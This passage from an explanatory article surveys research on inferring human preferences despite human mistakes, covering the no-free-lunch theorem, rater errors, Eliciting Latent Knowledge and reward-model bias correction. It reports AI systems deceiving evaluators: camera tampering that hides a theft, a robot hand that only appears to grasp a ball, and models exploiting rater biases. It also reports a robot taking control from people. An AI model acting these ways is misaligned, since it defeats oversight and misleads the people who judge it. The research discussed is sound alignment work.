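| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Smoke | Keep cigarettes away |
| Ignores reward: always smokes | Anything | Anything | Smoke | Impossible to say |

All three predict the behaviour perfectly, so watching for another thousand mornings would not favour any of them. The planner that ignores reward is close to how many people would describe addiction, so a learner cannot safely rule out all such planners in advance, even if they seem contrived.

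Watching the person in other situations does not help either. If they hide their cigarettes every night, a learner can still explain this as rational by assuming that they like hiding cigarettes, or as anti-rational by assuming that they dislike it. This problem is worse than the more familiar ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. A learner could resolve that ambiguity by watching an ideal driver in enough different conditions, but no range of conditions is enough if the driver may be irrational in unknown ways.

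The potential loss is large. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 and abstaining −1, or the reverse, and that the learner controls the cigarettes. If it guesses wrong, it falls 2 points short of the best result, which is the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin each morning, it averages zero, 1 point short of the best result, whichever reward is true. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a learner does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the maximum. Behaviour alone excludes no reward function, so the learner cannot rule that one out.

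*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, used the theorem to explain why Evans and colleagues could infer a taste for vegetarian food from trips to a doughnut shop. Their program was limited to six planners, none of them anti-rational. Even with so few, some of the evidence supported only either-or conclusions, for instance that a person either chooses very erratically or fails to foresee temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann do not count the limit as a fault, since the theorem means that any successful method needs some such restriction.

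Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise a normative assumption, and compare the theorem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The premise also affects what counts as help. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot should sometimes disobey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this implies a robot which best served such a person's reward function would take control away from that person. Nothing in the mathematics represents a person's right to run their own life, so the learner would respect that right only if someone had built it into the reward or the planner.

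### Why preferring simple explanations is not enough

Learning always involves choosing among explanations that fit the data, and the usual way to choose is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The planner that ignores reward looks contrived, so one might expect it to be more complex by this measure.

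A planner that ignores reward, paired with a reward that is always zero, can be almost as short as any pair that reproduces a person's behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour is a million symbols long. Any correct pair of planner and reward has to reproduce it too, so no pair can be much shorter. A few more symbols turn the program into a planner that ignores reward, and a few more supply the zero reward. In another pair that is almost as short, the reward is 1 for whatever the program would do and 0 for everything else, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward. Under this pair, the person never makes a mistake, so the learner is back to imitation.

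A sensible pair, which describes the person's biases as people would recognize them, is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair must include this bias and also specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that all this information makes the sensible pair more complex than the degenerate ones, but they present this as a conjecture.

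One critic of the paper objected that the sensible pair could be complex and still be the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If people act by planning towards goals, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour may contain those goals and that planning. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain them too, and would be slightly longer. Armstrong replied that the sensible pair carries information about biases that a program for behaviour alone does not need. The critic answered that this begged the question, because the information would add no length if the sensible pair were the shortest program. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but thought it less likely because people have long failed to find a simple way to infer biases from behaviour.

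The critic also argued that the same reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to find the laws of nature, since they too can construct contrived laws that fit every event. Armstrong argued that physicists would have solved their problem if they had unlimited data and could predict everything, but a learner that can predict everything a person does has only reached the start of Christiano's problem.

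This dispute does not settle the sign of the reward. An engineer can describe a careful driver as maximizing safety or as minimizing danger, and the two programs are about equally short and describe the same driving. But a learner that takes "danger" for the driver's reward function and maximizes it will do the opposite of what the driver wants. Mindermann and Armstrong show that the same reversal works for any pair of planner and reward function. Changing the sign of the reward and changing the planner to match keeps the behaviour the same and hardly changes the program's length. Simplicity therefore gives a learner no good reason to prefer a correct reward function to its exact opposite.

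These results depend on the programming language used to measure length. In a specially designed language, the sensible pair could be written as a single symbol, but the language's designer would already have to know the pair. Rohin Shah, introducing an informal version of the argument by Armstrong, adds that the proof uses one particular measure of simplicity. It does not clearly extend to the techniques machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he takes it as a sign that those techniques would not be enough either.

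### Predicting the teacher instead of the truth

Yudkowsky argues that learners that extrapolate from judgements also learn the mistakes in them, even though these learners may seem to avoid the theorem because they never divide behaviour into aims and mistakes. *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the errors of human raters as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". If so, the theory that best predicts their ratings also predicts their errors.

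A calculation shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose raters prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time, and a definite rule determines when they get it wrong. A learner that treats the errors as random has to record them separately, which takes on average

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits per rating

For 1,000 ratings, this comes to about 470 bits, or 59 characters of ordinary text. If the learner can express the rule behind the errors in fewer than 59 characters, learning the rule shortens its description of the data. With 100,000 ratings, the limit rises to about 5,900 characters, or roughly two pages. More data therefore increases the benefit of learning the errors. Random errors follow no rule, so a learner gains nothing by trying to predict them.

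This learner still has the concept of a better answer, since its theory amounts to "raters choose the better answer, except in these cases". But the ratings don't show whether the exceptions are mistakes or part of what the raters want. Choosing which part of the learner's theory to act on therefore still requires an error model.

Like Armstrong, Yudkowsky contrasts this with learning facts, where wrong predictions expose false beliefs. If a system's goal agrees with the right one on every training case, the system makes no errors in training, so nothing corrects the goal. He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the raters. His point about prediction is sound wherever errors follow a rule the learner can find. His conclusion also requires that the AI pursue the ratings themselves and be powerful enough to exploit every flaw in them.

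A learner can go wrong in a similar way even if the teacher makes no mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out whichever sequence leads to a video that people like. Some of these sequences might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor would have to account for the tampering. The designers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer.

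At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into terms that people understand. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. As long as people are right about every training case, the two give identical answers in training and differ only when the AI does something too complicated for people to follow. If the thief has tampered with the camera, for example, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel even one training case, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

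Christiano and colleagues think training might more naturally produce the translator than the simulator, since the predictor already models what is going on. They worry that the training data cannot guarantee this, so the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias.

Adjusting that bias has proved difficult. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a simulator's answers depend only on what people can see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. The reporter could draw random numbers from the predictor's internal state and use them to choose among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary more without being more truthful.

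Unlike the smoker's reward, the diamond's presence is a plain fact that someone could check by opening the vault. A few such checks, in cases where the video was misleading, would expose a human simulator. No inspection of the smoker's behaviour would reveal whether the reward for smoking is 1 or −1. The sceptics have therefore shown that easy cases are not enough to determine how a learner handles questions of fact in hard cases, and that no amount of behaviour is enough to determine a person's values.

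### The regress

Suppose a learner takes every instruction literally, and its teacher says, "Don't be so literal." The learner has to interpret that remark too, and decide whether it applies to all instructions or only the last one, and whether it applies to "stop". To do this, it needs a rule for interpreting comments on its interpretation. If the teacher can correct that rule as well, the learner needs a further rule for interpreting those corrections.

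If the chain stops at a rule that the teacher cannot correct, someone has to get that rule right in advance. If it never stops, nothing determines what the feedback means. The chain could also loop back on itself, so that the learner settles on a way of reading feedback that supports its own use. But a bad rule, such as "Disregard all criticism of this rule", can also support its own use. Demski's design was meant to reach a stable point of this kind, and which one it reached depended on where it started.

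Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, thinks a robot would have to do more than learn in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where it shares a reward function with a person but only the person knows the function. The robot would have to decide what to do when people's words and actions conflict, whether to tell them things they would rather not know, and how to value the lives of people who may never exist. People have not settled these questions themselves. Armstrong concludes that the robot would have to do moral philosophy "exactly as a human would", although nobody can define what that means.

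He also worried that the robot would manipulate people into confirming whichever reward was easiest to earn. Jessica Taylor, who commented on the essay, showed that this does not follow if the robot treats people's preferences as already fixed before it acts. In her example, the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 points if they do and −5 if they don't, so its expected value is

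0.4 · 5 − 0.6 · 5 = −1

The robot also assumes that the person will report their preference with 80% accuracy whether or not they have had the drug. It would learn nothing extra by giving them the drug, so it leaves them alone. Armstrong replied that a robot which assumed people were perfectly rational could still go wrong. If it predicted that someone would ask for more heroin after a forced dose, it might conclude that the person likes heroin in just those circumstances. On this account, the danger comes from a bad model of human error, not from learning a reward function in itself.

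Christiano, in the same discussion, preferred to leave the hard moral questions to a process of deliberation that people endorse. The robot would then have to learn how people want to think about these questions, but would not need the answers in advance. Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that AI would help equally with every kind of thinking. He expected it to speed up activities that people understand well mathematically, such as finding proofs, long before it sped up moral philosophy, where people are not even sure how to recognize a correct solution. Technology could then advance faster than the deliberation that was supposed to guide it. Christiano accepted that this could happen, but thought that philosophical mistakes would do only modest harm for a long time, and that researchers should treat them as a separate problem from keeping AI under control.

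### How people manage to understand each other

Despite the theorem, people infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree about who made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that the theorem also applies to people, who must therefore share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Like social skills, judging what someone wants feels simple. Most people can do it, but hardly anyone can explain it well enough to program it.

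This reply partly supports the optimists. If ordinary people hold these assumptions, then a set of assumptions good enough for everyday life exists and isn't impossibly large. A learner might also acquire them without anyone writing them down, by learning to predict which actions people would call mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann planned further work in this direction. Someone would still have to decide that people's judgements about mistakes should count, but that is one assumption rather than a list of human values.

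The human judgements these learners rely on are inconsistent. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research showing that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and surveys where the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. People also tend to overlook their own biases. A learner trained on such judgements would do best where people agree, and would have to choose between conflicting judgements elsewhere.

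To show how much a single assumption could help, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a spelling bee contestant who has to spell "normative". The contestant says "N, O, A", swears, calls themselves an idiot, blushes and looks at the floor. According to the theorem, a learner cannot conclude from this that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly unless it assumes something more, such as that shame and regret are evidence of having missed a goal. Simplicity then becomes useful again, because supposing that shame means much the same thing on every occasion is simpler than interpreting each blush separately.

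The same assumption helps with the smoker. Suppose the person says every evening that they regret having smoked. If the learner takes the regret as accurate, it can reject the rational explanation, that they smoke because they want to. It still cannot tell whether the person is anti-rational or smokes regardless of reward. But abstaining is better for them in either case, so the learner should keep the cigarettes away, even without a complete account of how they go wrong.

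But regret is only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against a learner that makes reducing shame its goal, since it could succeed by keeping people away from anything difficult. Expressions of regret can also be insincere. A smoker, for example, may express regret mainly to satisfy a doctor. *Normative assumptions* considers relying on everything people say about their values, but notes that people sometimes lie, mislead or leave things out. Observation alone cannot show how often this happens, because a smoker who regrets smoking and one who only claims to can say the same things and smoke the same amount.

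Evidence from inside the brain might help, because different computations can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may have a better one. She calls his bet. She might want to win his money or to charm him by letting him win hers, and for this one decision the two reward functions are exact opposites. If her brain judged from her cards that she would probably win, and she called for that reason, she wants the money. If it judged from Bob's confidence that she would probably lose, and she called for that reason, she wants to charm him.

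This goes beyond the theorem, which concerns only behaviour. But the learner has to know which activity in Alice's brain stands for cards and which for Bob, and that activity is not labelled. Even a complete description of the mechanism may allow several interpretations. Armstrong gives the example of a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch might have overridden the machine's preference, freed it from a constraint, or changed what it enjoys. All three descriptions fit even though the machine's whole program is known.

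### How much still has to be specified

One reader of Christiano's essay thought he had set the target too high. The reader argued that to avoid disaster, an AI needs to understand only the human limitations that bear on catastrophic actions, such as those that would deprive people of control, and that these limitations might be fairly simple to describe. It does not need to know whether people would prefer a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta. Another reader suggested that when a person's preferences are unclear, the AI should preserve their ability to choose, even if this sometimes gives them less than the best result.

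This would leave much less to specify, but someone would still have to supply assumptions that exclude readings such as one with the sign of the reward reversed, which would make the learner seek out catastrophes. Yudkowsky considers even this smaller target out of reach with current methods. He thinks that building an AI that accepts correction, without wanting exactly what people want, is less hopeless than teaching it all of human values, but still "lethally unworkable", because accepting correction conflicts with the way capable systems pursue goals. This is a different objection from the one about specification. The smaller target also gives up part of the original ambition, since a learner that knows only how to avoid catastrophe cannot design a better city than its teacher.

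Demski, who set out the regress, observed that each step up seems to gain something even though it brings a new specification problem. In the self-driving car example, the new problem is far easier than the old one. The car's designers assumed only that owners' orders are usually right, and that was enough for the car to learn any owner's preference, provided the preference stayed fixed. The assumption did not have to be precise, because a car that starts from even odds makes the same decisions at any assumed accuracy above 50%. It fails completely only if it assumes that orders are usually wrong, which is the anti-rational explanation again.

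It became easier because the car had just two preferences to choose between, and the owner's mistakes were random. Once lateness mattered, the designers needed to have thought of it. Christiano's doubts about cities and companies amount to a prediction that such additions will never end. Armstrong made a similar prediction in his exchange with the critic. He said that two bits would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but that other pairs, almost as bad, would then take their place. By the time someone had excluded those as well, they would have more or less defined the right pair by hand. Yet in their paper, he and Mindermann hope for a "small collection of normative facts" from which a learner could work out the rest.

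The theorem is compatible with both the prediction and the hope, because it shows that observation needs a supplement but sets no minimum size for it. If a slightly wrong error model leads to a slightly wrong reward function, designers can stop once their assumptions are roughly right. But if a small error can reverse the learner's conclusions, they may need something close to the complete description that Christiano thought nobody could write.

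## How accurate the learner's model of the teacher must be

If the learner's model of the teacher's errors is roughly right, the preferences it infers may be roughly right too, but even a slight mistake in the model may ruin them. Theorems and experiments give some support to both possibilities. Which one occurs depends on the kind of mistake and on how many reward functions the learner considers.

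### How a wrong model produces a false preference

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans described how a learner that misunderstands a person's options, information or long-term plans can explain their behaviour by a preference the person doesn't have. If the learner believes that a commuter could have taken the train on a day when no trains were running, it will infer that the commuter prefers to drive. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this may conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the learner may conclude that they want to reset them.

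Long-term plans cause subtler mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Each day she can wait or work, and working loses her 1 point. Finishing earns a reward, which the learner has to estimate. The reward shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a rational person would do the work on the first day or never. One learner assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After watching her wait for six days, it was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed all her behaviour to noise. A second learner also considered hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate effort and rewards, and never became confident that she didn't care about the paper.

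More data may not expose such a mistake. Suppose someone studies for 99 days to pass an exam on the hundredth. A learner that assumes they simply enjoy studying predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that accounts for the exam could predict all 100, but if it misjudges their study habits on two days, it gets only 98 right, and the false theory predicts better. Steinhardt and Evans thought it reasonable to object that the way people study would reveal their goal, but noted that models built on a correct insight do not always predict best. At the time, for example, models that treated language as a chain of words predicted text better than models based on grammatical structure.

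Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared how much irrationality and misunderstanding it each harm preference inference. They simulated people with different kinds of irrationality, and gave one learner the correct model of each person while another always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. The learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the two rewards are worth about the same. Some kinds of irrationality even made inference easier for a learner that knew about them. This supports the hope that a learner can infer people's preferences despite their mistakes, but only if its designers can supply the right model.

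### Learning the mistakes from data

Designers might let the learner work out a model of human error instead of choosing one themselves. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network as the planner. Given a task and a reward function, the network predicts what the person will do. Training can adjust the network, the reward function or both until the predictions match the person's behaviour.

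The no-free-lunch theorem rules out inferring both how a person plans and what they want from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues made further assumptions. Both of their methods assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first also assumed that the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trained a network to plan as the person does on those tasks, then held the network fixed while inferring the rewards in the others. The second method assumed instead that people are close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

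They tested both methods on 12 simulated demonstrators: an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each of these. The tasks were grids with seven squares containing rewards or penalties. The first method was given the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows how much of the best possible reward a perfect planner would earn by optimizing the inferred reward function. All four learners used the same kind of network, but two had a fixed assumption about the demonstrator instead of a learned planner. The overconfident demonstrator underestimates the risk of slipping off course. The tempted one discounts hyperbolically and fails to foresee that a small reward on the way will divert it.

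| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| Noisily rational | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Tempted, with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, but the network could only approximate planning, which reduced the learner's reward. With an exact planner in place of the network, the learner earned 98% when learning from the optimal demonstrator, about 10 points more than with the learned planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their figures put the two closer in size, since learning the planner gained 7 to 10 points on average over assuming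 noisy rationality.

The second method failed without its initial training on optimal behaviour. Acting on the rewards it inferred then earned about 3% of the maximum, roughly what a random guess would earn. Yet this version predicted the demonstrators' actions in new grids better than the version that worked. For the optimal demonstrator, its accuracy was 72%, against 64% for the working version. It had learned to predict behaviour without learning anything useful about what the demonstrator wanted, as the sceptics would expect.

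The assumption that made the method work was crude, however, and it still helped when the demonstrators were not optimal. This supports the view that a little outside information helps a lot. Such information may sometimes be available for real people too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah about the paper in 2020, pointed out that two lottery tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does, so experimenters know exactly how much more a person should want them. But the paper's demonstrators were all simulated, and each used the same planning method everywhere. Shah and colleagues accept that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

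In the same interview, Shah largely agreed that noisy rationality is a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and gives better actions a higher one. He expected it to fail when people make systematic mistakes, because to accept the true reward function, the learner would have to believe that the person was unlucky in the same way every time.

### When better models give better preferences

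Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the error in the inferred preferences shrinks as the model of the person improves. They measured the error in the model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the average, over what the person does, of the logarithm of how much more likely each action is than the model predicts. If a person chooses tea 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is

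0.8 · log(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.026

and it would be zero if the model were exactly right.

The first result from Hong and colleagues supports the sceptics. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small divergence between the learner's model and their actual behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose someone who prefers low settings on a dial behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except in a very narrow range near the top, where each exact setting is a billion times more likely than predicted. The range is so narrow that the person still hardly ever chooses a setting in it, so the overall divergence is tiny. But if the learner's only observation falls in that range, it will conclude that the person likes high settings. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the model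 has to be wrong exactly where the data fall.

Their second result gives a guarantee under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the probability of any given action must have a single peak as the person's preferences vary, and must fall away from that peak quickly enough. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should never switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more valuable to them. Under this condition,

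average of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence)

where θ is the list of numbers that describes what the person wants, θ̃ is the learner's estimate, and ‖θ̃ − θ‖² is the squared distance between them. The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the person's preferences. With c at 1, the divergence of 0.026 limits the typical error to about 0.23. Because the limit applies to the squared error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its size to halve the guaranteed error. If people's choices barely depend on what they want, c is close to zero and the guarantee is worth little.

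Hong and colleagues then simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping, did not look far enough ahead, or were still learning the task. In grid tasks and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the learner's model of these people led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The learner's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as they gradually changed its model of the player from a near-optimal one to an imitation of these ten people.

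This is the best evidence that partial progress on error models helps, but the tests were easy in that the learner had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the pad or the value of the goal. The guarantee also assumes that unlimited data would single out one reward function. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates their condition, and warn that someone who relied on the guarantee in such a case could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

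### Which mistakes a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes the standard models tolerate when data is unlimited. They first asked when a learner with a wrong model still infers a reward function with the right optimal behaviour. A learner that assumes people are perfectly optimal has no such guarantee under any misspecification. One that assumes noisy rationality succeeds as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action occasionally, whatever the pattern of their other mistakes. This is a substantial point in favour of the standard noisy-rationality model, but the guarantee doesn't cover a person whose systematic errors usually lead them to the wrong choice.

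The learner needs a more accurate model of the teacher to rank every way of behaving than to find only the best one. To rank them all, it can be wrong only about the value of β, which measures how rational the person is. This agrees with what Milli and colleagues found for their maximum-likelihood robot. None of the standard models guarantees that the learner will find the best behaviour if it misjudges how the person's actions affect the world or how heavily the person discounts the future. Even a learner with no misconceptions has no guarantee if these change after it has learned the reward.

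In these results, any difference in optimal behaviour or ranking, however slight, counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all ways of behaving in the same order, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if their rankings are exactly opposite.

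On this scale, small mistakes can have very large effects. If a learner misjudges the person's discount factor at all, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can be 0.5 or more. The discount factor is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose the learner assumes it is 0.99, and a reward function gives a bonus of 990 points for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. On entry, the penalty counts as 0.99 · 1,000 = 990 points, so the two cancel. The learner would expect the same behaviour with or without them, so it can't use the data to rule them out. But if the person's real factor is 0.95, the penalty counts as only 950 points on entry. Anyone who used this reward function with the correct factor would make pointless trips through the room for 40 points each. A smaller mistake needs a larger bonus to do the same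 damage, but the data set no limit on the bonus.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about how actions affect the world. They also show that a slight error in the observed behaviour can completely reverse the inferred preferences. This holds for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including noisy rationality. For example, if a nearly indifferent person chooses A over B 50.1% of the time, underestimating that frequency by 0.2 percentage points makes the learner infer that the person prefers B.

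Whether that reversal matters depends on what the learner does next. If it only makes the same choice on the person's behalf, the person loses almost nothing. The error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure, because the two reward functions are nearly equal. But people can seem indifferent to something because they can barely affect it. An office worker who saves or wastes a cup of water a day reveals very little about how much they value water. A learner that relied on the same evidence to manage a city's reservoir could do great harm if it got the sign of that value wrong. The more a learner can do that its teacher cannot, the stronger the case for Skalse and Abate's measure.

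Hong and colleagues also proved a limit on the harm from misjudging how far ahead people look. Their result is compatible with the example of the room because they assume that the data determine a unique reward function, which rules out a bonus and a charge that cancel. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They accept that their own analysis considers the worst case, in which a single bad pair of reward functions counts as failure, and that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their results. The remaining candidates must still include the true reward function, and they did not for Milli and colleagues' robot when features were missing. Steady improvement therefore depends on the designers already knowing roughly what form people's preferences take.

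### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A person who judges an AI's behaviour can be wrong about what the AI did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only moved in front of it. Evaluators watching on video thought it had grasped the ball and approved. Lang and Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), propose that the learner treat this approval as a judgement of what the evaluators believed had happened, so that it would learn that grasping the ball is good.

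They describe each behaviour by the strength of various features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. The evaluator gives each feature a fixed weight, which the learner does not know:

true value = sum over features of (actual strength × weight)

feedback = sum over features of (believed strength × weight)

If the learner knows what the evaluator believed about each example, it can use the feedback to solve for the evaluator's weights, then apply them to what the AI actually did. Suppose a reviewer gives 4 points to a working program because they miss its security flaw, and −6 to another working program with the same flaw, which they notice. The weight for "works" must be 4 and the weight for the flaw must be −10, so by the reviewer's own standards the first program should also score −6.

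This correction would be impossible if the reviewer had never noticed a flaw. Any weight for flaws would then fit the feedback, and a learner that picked a positive one would write insecure programs on purpose. Lang and Forré show that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly those changes to the weights that leave all the feedback the same but alter the value of some possible behaviour. The ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the examples. The evaluator can misjudge many examples as long as their beliefs cover enough combinations. Prior knowledge can also fill a gap. For example, if the learner knows that a child's dislike of moral lessons always matches their liking for scary stories, it needs feedback on only one of the two.

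The calculation depends on knowing the evaluator's beliefs. If the learner wrongly thinks the reviewer noticed the flaw in the first program, it will conclude that flaws are harmless or even good. Lang and Forré show that the learner can replace the exact model of these beliefs with a broader one, as long as the broader model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the proposal is preliminary and they did not test it.

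They also describe a trivial belief model with a single feature, "goodness". To use it, the learner would already have to know how good each behaviour is, which is what it is trying to find out. They therefore assume that a useful belief model is easier to obtain than the evaluator's values. This is plausible for security flaws, because a learner can often tell which ones a reviewer would miss. The sceptics' doubt applies to values that are harder to break down into features.

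### People who are still learning

A person's understanding of their own preferences may also change while the learner watches, as when the film viewer discovers a taste for thrillers. In May 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues published results showing that the learner's assumptions about such a person matter a great deal.

An observer can do almost as well as the viewer by copying their last choice, assuming only that the viewer's average loss shrinks towards zero. If the viewer loses at most 100 points over 10,000 choices, the observer loses at most 101. When the best choice depends on the situation, the observer can copy the last choice made in each one, losing at most one extra point per situation. But a viewer who has settled on thrillers may stop choosing comedies, and then the observer can't tell whether comedies are nearly as good or far worse.

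A viewer who becomes noisily rational keeps choosing both thrillers and comedies, so the observer can calculate the difference in their rewards. If the viewer chooses thrillers four times as often as comedies in the long run, the rewards differ by log(4)/β, or about 1.4 when β is 1. If β is actually 2, the difference is half as large, but thrillers still come first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer could also learn to predict this viewer's choices with an average error that shrinks to zero. The observer therefore needs only a modest assumption to match the person eventually, but needs a more detailed one to learn what they would want if their favourite were unavailable.

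### Biases that observation cannot reveal

Some people never converge on the truth because they misperceive the results of their choices. In *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026), Biechy, Li and colleagues examined whether an AI that sees only a user's actions could detect this. The simulated user repeatedly picks from several options, each with a fixed success rate, and correctly updates its beliefs based on what it thinks happened.

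In the simplest case, the user sees a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds at rate μ, the user experiences the rate

ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

Suppose the user notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. Options that succeed 60% and 40% of the time will seem to succeed 80% and 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really did succeed 80% and 70% of the time would behave exactly the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that, as a result, no method based on actions alone can reliably tell the two users apart, however much data it has.

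When the user is more likely to see a success after a real success than after a failure, the best option still looks best, so this does less damage. But if u is 0.3 and v is 0.7, the better option appears to succeed 46% of the time and the worse one 54%, and the user comes to prefer the worse option. As with the smoker, a learner that sees only the user's actions cannot rule out that it has the preference backwards.

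The prospects are better for confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. A user with this bias may stay with a poor option permanently, because the more confident they are in it, the less they notice its failures. The AI can test for the bias by making the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will lose confidence in the option, while a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many forced failures are enough to identify the bias with any chosen reliability, provided that the user is already confident in the option. The test can't detect the simpler bias in a user who never mistakes a failure for a success, because that user sees the same run of failures as an unbiased one.

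This supports the view that learners should act and ask questions as well as observe. But the method distinguishes between two kinds of user that its designers described in advance, and it requires the AI to deliberately make things go wrong for people. It is still an open question whether an AI could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers of AI assistants usually correct their reward models one bias at a time. If evaluators favour long answers, for instance, developers may subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, May 2026) shows that this can make the assistant exploit a different bias. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of an existing reward model minus a penalty for each word fragment in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but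 also overconfident. The model's accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, though not on a multiple-choice test. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty had caused the damage.

Standard tests can miss this because developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The assistant then learns to produce different answers, which may exploit flaws that hardly showed in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers the true quality of the answers, even if the test includes perfect judgements of every answer in the set. They also found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that its correction had succeeded.

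The result weakens the hope that each improvement to a model of human error will make the learner better. It does not contradict Hong and colleagues, whose guarantee depends on the total error in the model, because removing one bias can leave the total unchanged or increase it. The experiment with the length penalty also used only one small model and one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues show that developers can detect the problem by examining the assistant's answers after training. They recommend measuring how the length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers have changed, as well as whether the answers are correct. This requires developers to know which other biases to look for, and someone to be able to tell which answers are right.

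## Whether learners correct their teachers' errors or copy them

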